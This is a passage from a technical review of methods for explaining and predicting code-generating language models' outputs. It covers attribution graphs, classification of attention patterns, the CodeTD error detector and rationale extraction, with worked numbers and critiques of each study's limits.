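Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to count this indirect influence. They score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier one, whether it comes from the prompt or from the model. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each row adds up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the total influence over all routes is:

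total = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The sentence "Members get 10% off" can influence line 3 in four ways:

- directly: 0.02
- through line 1: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045
- through line 2: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- through line 1 and then line 2: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576

Its total score is about 0.72, although its direct score is only 0.02.

This is much like attention rollout, with generated lines in place of layers. The calculation assumes that influence passes along each route in simple proportion, and it ignores any text that made the model less likely to write what it did. It also can't show whether the model has come to rely less on the prompt. Every route leads back to the prompt, so the scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1 for every line, even if the model wrote line 1 purely from patterns learned in training.

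Walker and Ewetz tested the method on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models list facts, solve maths problems and answer questions that take several steps, but not write code. In the maths problems, they mixed irrelevant sentences with the necessary ones. For the larger Llama model, with scores based on removing sentences, the share of necessary sentences that received roughly equal credit rose from 26% to 44%.

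They also removed prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The graph identified influential sentences better than direct scores in all 80 comparisons in their main results. But the choice of direct scores often mattered more than whether they used the graph. On the maths problems, removal scores alone beat a combination of attention and integrated gradients used with the graph in three of the four models. The test favours removal scores, but the graph evidently doesn't make up for poor scores on the individual links.

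The programmer could measure direct and indirect influence without a graph. Suppose line 3 has a probability of 0.95. If she deletes the sentence about members but keeps the first two lines of code, the probability might fall to 0.90. If she also lets the model rewrite those two lines, the probability of line 3 might fall to 0.01. The sentence would then have a direct influence of 0.05 and a total influence of 0.94, and most of that total would come through the earlier code.

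Selective Prompt Anchoring amplifies only the prompt's direct influence, since both of its runs use the same code so far. ContextCite similarly misses influence that passes through earlier code when it scores one statement at a time. Direct attention to the prompt still matters, because errors can also spread through earlier code, as Tian and Zhang point out. If line 1 wrongly sets the rate to 0.2, line 2 will probably use it, and the model might detect the mistake only by attending to the prompt.

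### Predicting mistakes from attention

Attention patterns can also help predict whether code is correct. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treat each head's attention weights as an image. They removed small pieces of code from Java files, such as a name, a number or a closing bracket, and had three StarCoder2 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters fill them in. Each input had 256 tokens.

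They trained an image model called AP-MAE on 72 million of these pictures, hiding half of each picture for it to reconstruct. Before training, they took the logarithm of the attention weights, because a few very large ones would otherwise have dominated. They then used AP-MAE's internal representations to sort each head's patterns into types. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from these types alone whether StarCoder2 had filled the gap correctly.

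Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55 to 70% of the time, depending on the task. It was best at predicting whether the model would end a line correctly, with just over 70% accuracy for the largest model. Its accuracy for names was only 55 to 60%, a weak signal for the task most like completing `apply_discount`, where the model has to find a name in the surrounding code.

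*CodeTD* predicts whether a whole program is correct from how closely each head's attention connects the program to the prompt. The method defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them. It then links tokens, closest first, until all the generated code is connected to the prompt.

Suppose a model has written two tokens. The first token's largest attention weight on any prompt word is 0.4. The second token's weight is only 0.1 on the prompt but 0.7 on the first token. The two tokens join at a distance of 0.3 (1 − 0.7), and the pair joins the prompt at 0.6 (1 − 0.4), so the average distance is 0.45. The second token is connected to the prompt through the first, as line 3 was through the lines before it.

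This measure handles diffuse attention badly because it uses only the strongest links. If a generated token gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 100 prompt tokens, all of its attention is on the prompt. But it joins the prompt at a distance of 0.99, almost the same as if none of its attention were on the prompt.

The method calculates several such features for every head and trains a classifier on programs that have passed or failed their tests. The table shows how well it works on programs written by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Scores are ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so 50% is no better than guessing. MBPP is another set of short Python tasks, and BigCodeBench has harder tasks that use real libraries.

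| Detector | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 58.5% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Asking the model whether its code is right | 57.3% | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Best other attention-based detector | 81.7% | 77.6% | 67.6% |
| CodeTD | 86.4% | 81.2% | 69.2% |

Length alone predicts failure poorly for this model and the others tested, so the long failed programs in Tian and Zhang's study are weaker evidence that models go wrong because they have written too much.

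Using the detector to choose the most promising of 25 attempts at each HumanEval task raised DeepSeek-Coder's success rate from 39.1% to 56.7%. The detector works less well on unfamiliar tasks. After training on HumanEval, it scored 69.9% on MBPP, compared with 81.2% after training on MBPP.

### Why prediction is not explanation

Attention could predict errors without causing them. A difficult task might lead to both unusual attention patterns and incorrect code. A detector could then use the attention patterns to detect the errors, even if changing the attention wouldn't correct the code.

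*CodeTD* contains good evidence for this interpretation. The detector also works when one model writes a program and a different model then processes it to supply the attention maps. For most of the code-writing models, Magicoder's attention gave the best results. The attention of a model that didn't write a program can't have caused the program's errors, so the detector must respond at least partly to something about the finished program, such as how well it fits the task.

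By the paper's own account, the method also can't locate a bug or uncover all its root causes. The programmer could use it to decide which completions to check first, but not to find which part of her file had misled the model.

### Removing heads from the model

Katzy and colleagues intervened on the model. They used SHAP values to measure how far each attention head's pattern moved their classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". They then set the output of some of the heads with the most extreme values to zero, and reran the model on 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

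This helped most when the 15-billion-parameter model was ending lines, where it produced 271 more correct completions overall, a gain of 13.6 percentage points on the 2,000 cases. The largest gain for text strings was 112 completions, in the smallest model.

The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where completions aren't split evenly between right and wrong. Suppose the net gain of 271 came from repairing 300 wrong completions and spoiling 29 correct ones. If 90% of completions were already correct, the same rates would repair 3% of all completions and spoil 2.6%, for a gain of 0.4 points. The 13.6-point gain is also the largest from many combinations of tasks, models and numbers of heads, so it is probably partly luck.

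Removing too many heads made the models useless. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, performance on text strings collapsed after Katzy and colleagues removed 200 of the heads most associated with correct completions, or 100 of those most associated with incorrect ones. Performance on line endings collapsed after they removed 400 of the first group or 200 of the second. After the collapse, the model failed every completion it had previously got right. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the classifier seems to identify heads that matter for the model's performance.

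But it doesn't show what those heads do. Removing a few of the heads with the highest or the lowest SHAP values improved accuracy, and removing many destroyed it. If the values separated helpful heads from harmful ones, removing the two kinds should have had opposite effects. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms in the model compete to produce a completion, and that removing a few heads settles the competition. They say that this needs more research, and that their method finds patterns rather than explanations.

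Setting a head's output to zero removes the head's entire contribution, not only the effect of its attention weights, so the experiment shows that the head matters but not that its attention weights identify the influential tokens. Testing the attention weights would require changing which tokens the head attends to while keeping the rest of the head working.

### Explaining a line that depends on many tokens

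Another way to explain a piece of code is to look for a small part of the context that would be enough to produce it. Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, call such a set of tokens a rationale. They start with no context and repeatedly add whichever token most increases the probability of the model's actual next token, until that next token is the model's first choice.

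In one example, the rationale for the keyword `else` included a newline and the word "if" from an English description, rather than an `if` statement in the code. An explanation like this can show a programmer that the model got the right answer for a poor reason.

Language models don't normally process such fragments, so Palacio and colleagues first fine-tune a model to work with incomplete text. The rationale therefore describes the fine-tuned model, which may behave differently from the original. Their experiments also used small models.

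Adding one token at a time doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose the right completion has a probability of 0.1 with no context. Two tokens have no effect separately but raise it to 0.9 together, while a third raises it to 0.2 alone. The method picks the third token first and ends up with all three, although two would be enough. The method also tends to leave out tokens that could substitute for ones it has already picked. If two lines each show that `orders` is a list, the rationale needs only one of them.

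Palacio and colleagues found that single tokens scored very low, with a median below 0.012. When they grouped the tokens into categories such as loops, operators and names, the medians were mostly around 0.06 to 0.07. They conclude that the model's decisions come from "a broad, distributed attention to the overall context". But they didn't measure attention, and single tokens would also score low if they mattered mainly in combination or could replace one another.

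They also report that grouping the tokens cut the entropy of the rationales by about half, and take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But merging outcomes can never increase entropy, so even arbitrary groups would lower it somewhat. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would be a better test. For code completion, the rationales overlapped by only 7% with the tokens that programmers in the study chose.

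Using units of code instead of tokens is still a good idea, particularly for removal tests. A parser can divide a file into functions, statements and comments, and a researcher can often remove one of these without breaking the file. For example, she could keep the first line of `apply_discount` and replace its body with `pass`. If the completion stays the same, it probably depended only on the function's name and parameters, whereas a change would show that the model was also using the code inside.

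Rationales and removal tests provide different information, so it helps to use both on the same set of units. AT2 or a quick round of removing units one at a time could help identify which units to include.

| Keep only these units | Remove only these units | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same completion | Different completion | The influence is concentrated in these units |
| Same completion | Same completion | Other code, or the model's training, can replace them |
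| Different completion | Different completion | They matter but also need other code |
| Different completion | Same completion | They matter little, or only as part of a larger group |

Removing random sets of the same size would show whether the chosen units are special or the influence is spread across the file.

With code, researchers can also run the program's tests on both versions of a completion to check whether a change affects behaviour or only style. For example, a model might write `subtotal * (1 - rate)` instead of `subtotal - discount` after someone deletes a comment. The probability of the original text would fall sharply, although the program would still give the same result.

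None of these experiments covers a whole repository or a coding agent that works through a task in many steps. Katzy and colleagues used inputs of 256 tokens, and *CodeTD* limited the HumanEval prompts and programs to 512 tokens combined. The models that wrote the code in these studies date from 2024 or earlier.

Indirect influence is likely to matter more for agents. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file to find the pricing code, then edits that code. Hiding the configuration file just before the edit might change nothing, because the agent has already found the code. Hiding it from the start might lead the agent to edit a different file. Researchers would need to run both tests, and repeat each one because agents don't always take the same steps. Hiding each of 20 files from the start, with five runs per file, would take 100 complete runs.
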